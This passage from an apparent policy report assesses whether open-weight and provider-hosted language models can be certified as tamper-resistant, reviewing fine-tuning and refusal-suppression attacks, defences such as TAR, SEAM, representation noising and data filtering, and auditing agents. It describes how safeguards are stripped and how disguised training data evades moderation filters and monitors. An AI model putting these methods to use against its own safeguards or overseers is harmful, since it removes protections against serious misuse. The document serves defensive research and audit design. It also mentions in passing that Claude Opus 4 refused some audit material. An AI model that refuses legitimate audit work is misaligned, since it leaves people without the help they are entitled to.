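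In a smaller set of experiments, larger models were no harder to alter. After 30 trials with 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter versions. A second attack brought Qwen3-32B to 0.88, about the same as the smaller model. These preliminary results give no reason to expect that size alone protects a model, but they cover only two larger models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is 40 times the size of Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

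### Following the whole training run

A test that measures a model only before and after an attack cannot distinguish safeguards that fail at step 50 from safeguards that fail at step 400. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, proposed measuring the model every 100 steps. At each step t, they multiply a safety score by a capability score, then add up the results over the run. Their reported values are all below 1, which implies that they also divide by the length of the run, T:

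$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t) \times \text{Capability}(t)\, dt$$

TRI stands for tamper resistance integral. Safety is the share of WMDP-bio questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests.

Suppose two models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout a 500-step attack, and the safety of both drops from 0.7 to 0.4. If the first model's safety drops at step 400, its TRI is (400 × 0.42 + 100 × 0.24)/500 = 0.38. If the second model's safety drops at step 50, its TRI is 0.26. The two models would score the same if they were tested only after the attack.

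Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven models this way. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358, although it had no special defence against tampering. The version of Llama 3 8B with TAR came last, with 0.145 in the ranking and 0.161 in the accompanying text. Its average safety was high, at 0.917, but its capability was only 0.144. Guessing on four-option questions gives a safety of 0.75, so 0.917 suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer.

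The TRI is useful for comparing defences but less suitable for a certificate. It is an average, so a model that stays safe for a long period can score well even if it ends up dangerous, and an attacker can keep the final copy. Models that never knew much biology also score better. Small differences in score mean little because each benchmark used only 100 questions. For example, one defended version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.321 and the undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316, and the two also differ in base model. A regulator would learn more from the underlying curve, which shows roughly when the model crossed the permitted level of harmfulness.

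### Tampering without training

An attacker who has a model's weights may not need to train it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested three models: Qwen3.5-9B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with safety built into its original training, and a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a safeguard meant to make it self-destruct under harmful training. The paper tried two classes of tampering that take fewer resources than training. In one, the attacker controls the model's standing instructions and the opening of its answer. In the other, the attacker suppresses refusal in the model's internal representations.

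Both produced substantially more harmful answers, including in models with safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. The sample is small and two of the three models are tiny by current standards, but the finding fits the Financial Times tests, which removed refusals without any further training. *TamperBench* includes one attack on internal representations among its nine threats, which had comparatively mild effects on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but it does not include the suppression of refusal. A model could therefore pass all nine tests and still have its refusals removed by one of the cheapest known methods.

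The workshop paper recommends testing at three levels before release: prompts, internal representations and weights.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 117 billion parameters, OpenAI tested whether an altered copy could help someone cause serious harm. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget that could reach seven figures in dollars, but who lacked the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

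OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, which brought the refusal rate close to zero without reducing the model's general ability. It then trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in cybersecurity, with 264 hacking exercises. OpenAI tested whether either copy would reach "High" capability under its own risk framework, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

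The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. The researchers also compared the biology copy with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see how much the release would add to what people could already download. They did not fine-tune these three models to be dangerous, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do and overstates what gpt-oss added.

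Removing refusals made a large difference in biology. The released model scored zero on detailed questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the altered copy scored above the human expert baseline. The altered copy remained below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

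Training did little to improve the model's cybersecurity skills. The altered copy scored slightly higher than the original on professional-level exercises, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the copy still scored below o3. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general problems such as poor time management, and estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. These results are a poor guide to current open-weight models, since GLM-5.3 has produced working exploits for Firefox.

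OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion that the model did not reach High in either field. Of the published tests, this one comes closest to what a certificate about dangerous ability would need, but its result depends on how much effort OpenAI put into it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out. They also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a large step.

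Three outside parties reviewed the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11. METR (2025) made 17 of the 22, under a nondisclosure agreement and within a narrow scope. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's, but the table in METR's review adds up to eight. The changes included more training data on faulty protocols and corrections to a test that had overestimated performance.

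The most serious gap was that OpenAI did not disclose its internal thresholds for High capability in biology or explain how it had chosen them, though it told METR that it had set them in advance. Without the thresholds, an outsider can check the measurements but not the conclusion about whether the model reached High capability. METR also notes that the review did not cover better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the new weights.

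### Tests of the 2026 releases

Before gpt-oss, developers tended to report only how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues cite the 2024 Gemma and Llama 3 reports as examples.

It is harder to tell what developers have done in 2026. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announces a 30-billion-parameter model, released in August under a permissive licence and intended for uses such as coding and document analysis. A launch announcement is not enough to establish whether Meta tested altered copies. On this evidence, it would be unfair to say that particular developers skipped the test.

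A comparable report would state the attacker budget, the classes of tampering, the number of runs, the threshold and the scores of the altered copies. Cost is not a good reason to omit these, at least for refusals, because a search like the one in *TamperBench* would cost at most about $4,000 in training for a model the size of Muse Glimmer, by the earlier estimate.

### How much a clean result proves

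A run of failed attacks is weak evidence of resistance, and a simple calculation shows how weak.

Suppose an auditor draws 40 settings independently and at random from a stated range, and every attack fails. If p is the share of settings in that range that would succeed, the chance of 40 failures is (1 − p)⁴⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{40} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 7.2\%$$

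Despite the clean result, one attack setting in fourteen could still work. At that rate, an attacker who makes 40 similar attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.072)⁴⁰, or 95%. The true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot show that.

More trials help, though slowly:

| Trials by the auditor, all failed | Upper bound on share of successful settings | Chance that 40 attempts succeed at that rate |
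|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 70% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 26% |
| 2,340 | 0.13% | 5% |

To limit an attacker with 40 attempts to a 5% chance of success, the auditor needs about 2,340 trials, roughly 58 times as many as the attacker. For one attack on an 8-billion-parameter model, at $3.40 per trial, that would cost about $8,000. If each run cost $1 million, the low end of the budget OpenAI assumed, even 40 runs would cost $40 million. This statistical assurance is therefore affordable for cheap attacks on small models, but hardly for worst-case tests of dangerous ability.

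Even these figures are optimistic, because real attackers learn from failures and focus on the settings that come closest to working, rather than choosing at random. The search program in *TamperBench* also uses earlier results to choose later settings, so its trials are not independent and the formula would not strictly apply if the program found no successful attack.

The bound also depends on the range of settings the auditor chose. If every successful setting lies in a band that makes up 5% of the range, forty random trials would miss the band about one time in eight, while an attacker who knew where it was would succeed on the first attempt. A developer could make the bound look better by adding useless settings to the range. The calculation also does not cover methods outside the range.

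Finally, once one attacker succeeds, everyone else can download the altered copy, so the risk depends on the total number of attempts by all attackers. At a success rate of 0.13%, the lowest in the table, 1,000 attempts have about a 72% chance of producing at least one working copy.

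## Do current defences survive independent testing?

None of the best-known defences has withstood attacks chosen by outside researchers, although filtering dangerous material out of the training data has come closest. Developers have tried four main approaches. TAR trains the model against simulated attacks. SEAM alters the model so that harmful training also damages its general ability. Representation noising scrambles the internal patterns that harmful training would build on. Data filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

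### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues proposed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and published a revised version at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

The method begins with a model that already has some safeguard, such as refusal training or an attempt at unlearning. The training program copies the model, runs a short simulated attack on the copy, and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage, and repeats the cycle hundreds of times. In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

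$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, L_TR measures how harmful the attacked model is, and 𝔼 is the average over many attacks. L_retain measures lost usefulness, and it rises when the model gets worse at predicting harmless text or when its internal signals on that text drift from what they were before this training. The two λs set the balance between reducing harm and preserving usefulness.

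The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. An earlier method rewarded the model for making large errors on dangerous text after an attack, but the resulting models' error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then quickly fell. For dangerous knowledge, TAR instead rewards the attacked copy for being uncertain, with its probability spread as evenly as possible over all the words that could come next. For refusals, it rewards the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

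TAR also relies on an approximation, because a simulated attack can last 64 steps and it may be infeasible to calculate exactly how changing the original weights would affect the result. It instead calculates the adjustment that would make the attacked copy less harmful and applies it to the original. This assumes that an attack would move the adjusted weights in much the same way as it moved the original ones.

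The 2025 version reports these results for Llama-3-8B, as percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%.

| Restricted subject | General knowledge: original → TAR | Restricted subject: original | Restricted subject: TAR before attack | Restricted subject: TAR after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3 → 54.7 | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | 68.2 → 56.5 | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
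| Cybersecurity | 68.2 → 60.7 | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

These are large effects. In biosecurity, the other defences that the researchers tried let the score climb back to between 61% and 66%.

However, the durability claim weakened between versions. The 2024 abstract said the safeguards could withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps, and the paper put the upper limit at 5,000. The ICLR version (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) claims only hundreds of steps. The average biosecurity score after an attack also rose, from 31.3% to 35.2%, but scores for rival defences rose too, so the later attacks were probably stronger.

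The 35.2% is an average over 26 attacks, so it also doesn't show how much the strongest attack recovered. The average would be roughly the same if four attacks recovered all the knowledge and the other 22 recovered none.

Outside tests of TAR were less favourable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites two, a 2024 study of the durability of safeguards by Qi and others and a 2025 study by Che and others. It reports that both found TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the model's writing much less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Casper and colleagues conclude from Qi's study and similar work that results depend heavily on the training settings, and that a defence that withstands one kind of tampering can fail against another. In the later *TamperBench* tests, TAR likewise reduced the worst case only slightly and left the model much weaker.

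### SEAM: making harmful training backfire

*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) introduced SEAM, a defence meant to make a model useless once an attacker has trained it on harmful data, rather than to prevent that training.

It does this by linking two directions in the space of weights. Let g_harm be the slope of the model's error on harmful answers and g_useful the slope of its error on ordinary ones. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, write SEAM's central loss as the cosine of the angle between them:

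$$L_{\text{SD}} = \cos(g_{\text{harm}},\, g_{\text{useful}})$$

The cosine is 1 when the slopes point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. SEAM trains the model to make the cosine as low as possible.

A short calculation shows why this should work. A step of harmful training with a small learning rate η moves the weights by −η g_harm. To a first approximation, the error on ordinary tasks changes by

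$$\Delta L_{\text{useful}} \approx -\eta\,\lVert g_{\text{harm}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{useful}}\rVert\,\cos(g_{\text{harm}}, g_{\text{useful}})$$

When the cosine is negative, the right side is positive, so each step that makes the model better at giving harmful answers also makes it worse at everything else.

An attack of only a few steps might end before the damage becomes serious, so SEAM adds a term that moves the model further from harmful answers before release, giving an attacker further to go. Another term trains the model on refusals, which helps keep its handling of harmful prompts stable. Calculating each weight's exact effect on the cosine would require the Hessian, a huge matrix of second derivatives, so SEAM approximates the effect without it.

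The formula describes the slopes only at the weights where it is evaluated. The slopes change as an attack moves the weights, so a negative cosine at release does not guarantee a negative cosine a hundred steps later. SEAM also offers no protection against an attacker who never trains the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found this weakness in a small model with a self-destruct safeguard. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues showed that simple, well-known methods can defeat defences against harmful fine-tuning, including TAR and SEAM.

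### Representation noising: scrambling what training would build on

As a model reads a text, each of its layers turns the text into a list of numbers called a representation. Ordinary safety training changes the answers but leaves the representations of harmful text well organised, which may be why further training restores harmful answers so quickly. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, try to destroy that organisation with a loss in three parts:

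$$L = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term is the model's error on harmless text, which should stay low. The noise term measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise, and minimising it scrambles those representations layer by layer. The ascent term is the model's error on harmful answers, which training increases because the term has a minus sign. The constants α and β set the strength of the last two terms.

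Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers at three learning rates. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the unprotected model's score rose from 0.05 to as much as 0.74, while the protected model's score never exceeded 0.13. Without the noise term, the model lost its protection and reached 0.77 under the strongest attack, which supports the idea that raising the error alone leaves too much in the model that an attacker can use.

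The tests covered a narrow range of attackers. The highest learning rate was less than three times the lowest, and Rosati and colleagues claim protection only against harmful data of the same general kind as the data the defender used. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the method against their own wider set of attacks and found that it was not robust. They were promoting a rival defence, but their result agrees with the limits that Rosati and colleagues had acknowledged.

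Representation noising is meant to slow recovery by removing information about harmful text from a model's representations. The one-weight counterexample of Rosati, Carbo and colleagues shows that, also in theory, removing information cannot guarantee slow recovery. Rosati also co-wrote the representation noising paper.

### Thousands of examples, hundreds of steps

The review by Casper and colleagues finds the same pattern across the field. Developers claim that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but in tests by outsiders the defences fail within several hundred steps. The two figures are not directly comparable because one counts examples and the other counts steps. Ordinary safety training and unlearning fail within dozens of steps.

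*TamperBench* gives both figures in steps, but examples and steps are different units. One pass through 10,000 examples takes 1,250 steps with eight examples per step, and only about 156 with 64. The difference in units may therefore explain some of the gap between developers and outsiders, but it cannot explain all of it, because the two versions of the TAR paper both count steps and still differ by about a factor of ten.

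According to the review, models whose defences withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency. The review also suggests that training against a wider mix of attacks might help, because defences such as TAR train against only a narrow class. When the review appeared in March 2026, no benchmark had compared all the main types of defence.

### When the attacker departs from the simulation

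In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (November 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested how four published defences perform when real attackers differ from the ones a developer had in mind. They changed one part of the attack at a time. The defences were IMMA, MIMA, CLAMP and CondNum, which is the condition-number method of Zheng and colleagues.

Most of the experiments used image models, and the "harmful" abilities were harmless stand-ins, such as imitating a painter's style or recognising types of car. Li and colleagues measured protection by comparing how well the protected and original models performed the unwanted task after the same attack:

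$$\text{protection} = \frac{U_{\text{original}} - U_{\text{protected}}}{U_{\text{original}}} \times 100\%$$

U is performance after the attack. A value of 100% means the attacker gained nothing from the protected model, 0% means the defence made no difference, and a negative value means the protected model was better at the unwanted task than the original.

Three kinds of mismatch weakened the defences. The attacker could use different harmful data, including data altered to suit the released model. They could also train with different settings, such as another learning rate, or start from a mathematically equivalent form of the weights, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues did. The table shows one example for each defence.

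| Defence and unwanted task | Mismatch | Protection against the expected attack | Protection after the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA, one artist's style | Harmful data | 23.6% | −1.5% |
| MIMA, styles of several artists (average of four groups) | Learning rate | 20.8% | −5.3% |
| CondNum, recognising vehicles | Method of updating the weights | 35.6% | 10.1% |
| CLAMP, one artist's style | Equivalent form of the weights | 30.5% | 7.0% |

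These are some of the larger drops. For another artist, CLAMP's protection fell only from 37.2% to 31.9% when the researchers combined several changes to the data. But even against the expected attack, protection is modest, since 20% protection leaves the attacker with four-fifths of the performance they would get from an unprotected model.

Li and colleagues also checked whether a developer could fix the problem by anticipating it. They trained IMMA with five different text prompts instead of one, but an unfamiliar prompt still weakened it for all five artists. They then trained IMMA and CLAMP at the attacker's higher learning rate, but protection stayed below its original level in every case.

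The study's results for language models cover only CLAMP, tested on three models with 1.5 to 2 billion parameters. The protected models gave harmful answers to 0.6% to 4.8% of requests after the expected attack, and to 60% to 82% after an attack with data tailored to the released model. The tailored data made the original models far more harmful too, so the attack did more than undo the defence.

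The expected attack was also weak. CLAMP appeared to provide 80% protection for one of the models, because the protected version gave harmful answers to only 1.2% of requests. The formula implies that the unprotected version gave harmful answers to only about 6%. In 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on ten examples raised that rate to 50% or more, although the models and graders were different. An auditor should therefore always report the result for the unprotected model, because a defence can look strong when the attack would have done little harm anyway.

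The study did not test TAR, SEAM or representation noising. TAR seems likely to share the weakness because it also trains against simulated attackers, and the earlier outside tests of TAR suggest the same. The study gives auditors a reason to try the same mismatches on SEAM and representation noising, but it has no results for either.

### Filtering: leaving the knowledge out

Filtering the training data doesn't require guessing how an attacker will fine-tune the model. If the model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker has to teach it to the model, which should take more effort than restoring knowledge that safety training suppressed.

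O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which included more specialised text. To build the filter, they had another language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms.

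The stronger version discarded every flagged document, or 8.42% of the main training documents and 9.36% of those in the final stage. For the final stage, the weaker version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier that could tell dangerous from ordinary biology, and discarded only 4.96%. Filtering with the classifier added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The filtered models scored low on dangerous biology and, according to the paper, resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of related text. That is more than ten times as much as models withstood with the best defences the researchers added after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

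This is the strongest published result of its kind for a language model, but it still describes a cheap attack. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the computing comes to

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}$$

That is a little under nine hours on one GPU, or about $26. Casper and colleagues also note that overcoming resistance to thousands of steps may cost an attacker only tens of dollars. Data could be a larger obstacle. If none of it repeated, 300 million tokens would be roughly 225 million words of specialised text, but the review says it is unclear how much of a barrier finding such data would be.

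Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also weakened the claim by rewriting the filtered model's weights, which removed its apparent resistance on its training questions. This is compatible with the result from O'Brien and colleagues, who attacked the weights as released. The 10,000-step figure therefore applies to the weights in their released form, but an attacker can use a different form.

O'Brien and colleagues found a more basic weakness. The filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt supplied the missing information, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breaking, a defence that redirects the model's internal signals when it processes harmful text, helped prevent this. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

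It is unclear how useful a model that has never learned virology would be to someone planning an attack. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. Such a model might be worse at finding the right paper and noticing what the paper leaves out. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this in large models.

Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. According to the review, it can keep out knowledge of a whole scientific field but does not give lasting protection against toxic language or willingness to answer harmful requests. It also hasn't worked well for narrow scientific topics. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders use the same knowledge, so it may be impossible to remove one use without the other. Even in biology, success seems to depend on how the filtering is done. Casper and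 colleagues report that OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective, but developers publish too little about their filters for outsiders to work out why.

It is also uncertain whether filtering works as well on larger models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50% on WMDP-Bio, so they tested filtering on weak models. Larger models learn more from each document and might pick up dangerous knowledge from the small amount of harmful text that a filter misses. A developer may discover such a failure only after training, and would then have to start again. Under the earlier assumptions, the computing for another run would cost about $47,000 for a model of this size, and vastly more for a leading one.

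### What the defences cost honest users

TAR most clearly reduces a model's ordinary usefulness. In the biosecurity experiment, accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. Since guessing scores 25%, the model lost about 30% of its above-chance score. In the cybersecurity experiment, it lost about 17%. These scores exclude questions on the restricted subject, so they do not measure how much harmless biology or computer science knowledge the model lost along with the dangerous knowledge.

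Honest customers may also have trouble fine-tuning a model protected by TAR. TAR's loss penalizes the model for doing worse on ordinary text but doesn't include simulated harmless fine-tuning, so training doesn't directly reward the model for remaining easy to adapt.

The cosine that explains SEAM's defence is the same in both directions, so a step of ordinary training should also make the model slightly worse at harmful answers. If that held up in practice, SEAM would protect honest users against accidental loss of safety. But customers whose legitimate data look harmful, such as a company training a model to recognise abusive messages, could damage the model by training it. Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM and found that safeguards generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions.

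Rosati and colleagues report that representation noising preserves a model's general ability and lets people train it on harmless tasks. It looks better than TAR on both counts, but its resistance to harmful fine-tuning failed in tests by TAR's developers.

Filtering interferes least with most uses, because a filtered model lacks only some knowledge and can still be trained normally for harmless purposes. But Casper and colleagues note that the filter also removed many harmless documents. A vaccine researcher who needs the missing virology has to restore it through further training. The same training would restore it for an attacker, so any difficulty filtering creates for attackers also affects researchers.

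### Which of the three claims could a certificate make?

The evidence does not support certifying that a model will keep refusing harmful requests under deliberate attack. *TamperBench* got harmful answers from every model it tested at a cost a hobbyist could afford, and none of the defences above has been shown to do better against an attacker free to choose the method. An auditor could still measure how much safety a model loses after fine-tuning on a list of common harmless datasets. That would help the company building a school tutor, provided the auditor listed the datasets on the certificate and stated that it did not cover attacks.

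An auditor could reasonably certify that a developer filtered the training data in a stated way and that the released model scored near chance on a stated test of dangerous knowledge. The claim that the missing knowledge is hard to restore has much weaker support. An auditor could certify it only for the attacks they tried, which should include attacks on versions of the model whose weights have been rewritten without changing its outputs. The certificate would also have to state whether the model can use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

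The best-supported claim is that a model stays below a danger threshold after worst-case fine-tuning, but the evidence supports it only for a particular model and attacker budget at a particular date. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss shows that a developer can produce this evidence. Its conclusion depended on the fine-tuned model's limited capabilities, not on a defence that withstood fine-tuning, so the same conclusion will be harder to reach for more capable models unless defences improve. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

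## What can be certified when fine-tuning runs on the provider's servers?

When fine-tuning runs on the provider's servers, an auditor can certify how often the provider stops harmful jobs and how quickly it reacts to the ones it misses. Unlike a certificate for an open-weight model, which covers a fixed file, this certificate covers a service that changes whenever the provider replaces a model, adjusts a filter or cuts its review staff. A good result may therefore be out of date within months.

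The provider also has many more chances to stop an attack than a developer who has released the weights. An attacker cannot edit the weights directly or try thousands of settings in private, because every attempt runs on the provider's machines under somebody's account. A service could therefore be certified even if its model would fail to resist every attack in *TamperBench*, as long as nobody steals the weights.

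### Checking customers and their data

Before accepting a job, the provider can ask for proof of identity, check payment details and look up how long the organisation has been a customer. These checks link each job to a person or company and make it harder for banned users to return. They don't show what the job will do to the model, because an honest company can weaken a model's safeguards by accident and a criminal can use another company's account.

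The provider can screen the training data with a classifier that looks for harmful content. In a check Microsoft described in March 2025, the job failed if the filter found harmful content above a set severity. The customer was not charged and received a list of the categories responsible. The list helps honest customers fix their files, but it also shows attackers, at no charge, which categories the filter detected.

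Screening works best on openly harmful examples, but harmful training data can be disguised so that no single example looks harmful. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran the data from eight published attacks through OpenAI's moderation filter. The filter flagged nothing in most of the datasets. In one of the others, it flagged some ordinary examples but none of the malicious ones.

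Filters also stop harmless jobs. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, customers complain that the service rejected clean files as unsafe without explaining why. Nobody has verified these complaints, and a malicious customer might well make the same ones. They still show why an auditor has to measure false alarms as well as missed attacks.

### Changing the training itself

Because the provider runs the training, it can reduce what the model learns from harmful examples that get past the filter. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, do this by giving each training example a weight. For an example with prompt x and desired answer y, they calculate

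$$r = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

π is the probability that the current model assigns to an answer, and y_refusal is a stock refusal. The score r is high when the model finds the customer's answer much more likely than a refusal. The second formula turns the scores of all the examples in a batch into weights that add up to 1, and τ controls how much the weights differ.

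Suppose a batch contains two examples and τ is 1. The model assigns the customer's answer nine times the probability of a refusal in the first example, and one-ninth the probability of a refusal in the second. The first example gets a weight of 98.8% and the second 1.2%, so the model learns almost nothing from the second.

Before any customer uses the model, the provider also moves its weights to a region where small changes to them barely affect the error on harmful answers. It then trains the model to keep preferring refusals after a simulated step of harmful training.

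The main experiments used Llama-2-7B and customer datasets in which 20% of the examples were harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models gave harmful answers to an average of 33.57% of malicious prompts across four tasks. With Antibody the average was 7.04%, and performance on the customers' tasks was about the same (63.51% against 62.61%). But Antibody's results varied widely between tasks, with a harmful answer rate below 1.5% on three of them and 24.18% on the fourth, a set of general instructions. An attacker who knew this would mix harmful examples into general instructions.

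The weights also depend on the model recognising harmful prompts. If an example looks harmless, the model is unlikely to predict a refusal, so the example will probably get a normal weight. The main tests used openly harmful examples, many of which a filter might have caught anyway, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters.

Antibody's protection weakened when Nguyen and colleagues raised the learning rate far enough. This would be a serious flaw if the weights were downloadable, but a provider that runs the fine-tuning can cap the rate.

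No single control is likely to be enough. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that a defence at one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. An auditor therefore has to test all the controls together.

### Testing the altered model before use

The provider can test a fine-tuned model before letting the customer use it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, describes tests in 13 categories, including violence, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. OpenAI sets the pass marks in advance, but the guide doesn't give them. None of the categories is specifically about biological weapons or hacking,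 although the one for illegal acts could include both.

A fixed set of test prompts can miss a model that misbehaves only when a request follows a pattern known to the attacker. Egler and colleagues tried to solve this with an auditing agent, an AI model that investigates each fine-tuning job and can adapt its tests to what it finds in the training data. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, could read examples from the data, request a summary of the dataset, question both the original and fine-tuned models, and run short programs. It could also give the fine-tuned model the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, either as written or rewritten to fit a pattern in the data. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

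They tested the agent on eight malicious models and five harmless ones, all made by fine-tuning OpenAI models. For each set of tools, they ran 20 audits per model, or 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of harmless ones. The table shows the share of audits of malicious models that scored above each of two thresholds, one with no false alarms and one with a false alarm rate of up to 1%.

| What the agent could use | Detected, no false alarms | Detected, 1% false alarms |
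|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Standard harmful instructions | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| Training data, questions and rewritten instructions | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Ten audits with data and questions, then a final audit that reviews them | 49.4% | 50.7% |

The training data were the most useful single source, because the agent could use them to decide what to try on the model. Testing the model without looking at the data, as happens with a fixed set of prompts, caught fewer than one in five.

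The best result, a 56.2% detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, depends heavily on one audit. There were 100 harmless audits, so a 1% false-alarm rate is a single false alarm, and moving the threshold to remove it cut the detection rate to 6.2%. The 100 audits also covered only five harmless models, so they represent little of the variety of jobs that real customers submit.

Some of the high scores for harmless models were understandable. One model, trained on Kashmiri, a language with little text available for training AI models, occasionally answered harmful requests. But the agent also gave high scores to a model trained on protein data because it wrongly flagged the data as containing false medical information. A provider that relied on such an agent could block legitimate medical research.

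The 56.2% is an average over eight attacks, and a real attacker would choose the one the agent catches least often. The agent did worst on an attack whose data contained no hint of harm. Attackers may also learn to mislead the agent. Egler and colleagues tried to distract it and failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. An audit that used only the data and questions cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. The version with ten audits and a final review would presumably cost more than $10. Newer models might do better than Claude Sonnet 4 if their safeguards let them do the work. The researchers avoided the stronger Claude Opus 4 because it refused to handle some of the material.

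### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% causes trouble when few customers are malicious. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are malicious, and uses the agent with all its tools. It catches 0.562 × 100 ≈ 56 malicious jobs and misses 44. It also flags 0.01 × 99,900 = 999 legitimate ones. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{56.2}{56.2 + 999} \approx 5.3\%$$

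or about one in nineteen. The result depends heavily on how many jobs are malicious, which outsiders do not know:

| Malicious jobs in 100,000 | Malicious jobs caught | Legitimate jobs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 56 | 999 | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 562 | 990 | 36% |

The true false-alarm rate could also be far from 1%, since one false alarm in 100 audits is consistent with any rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, even if the audits were independent. At 5.4%, the provider would flag about 5,400 legitimate jobs to catch the same 56 malicious ones, and only 1% of its flags would be correct.

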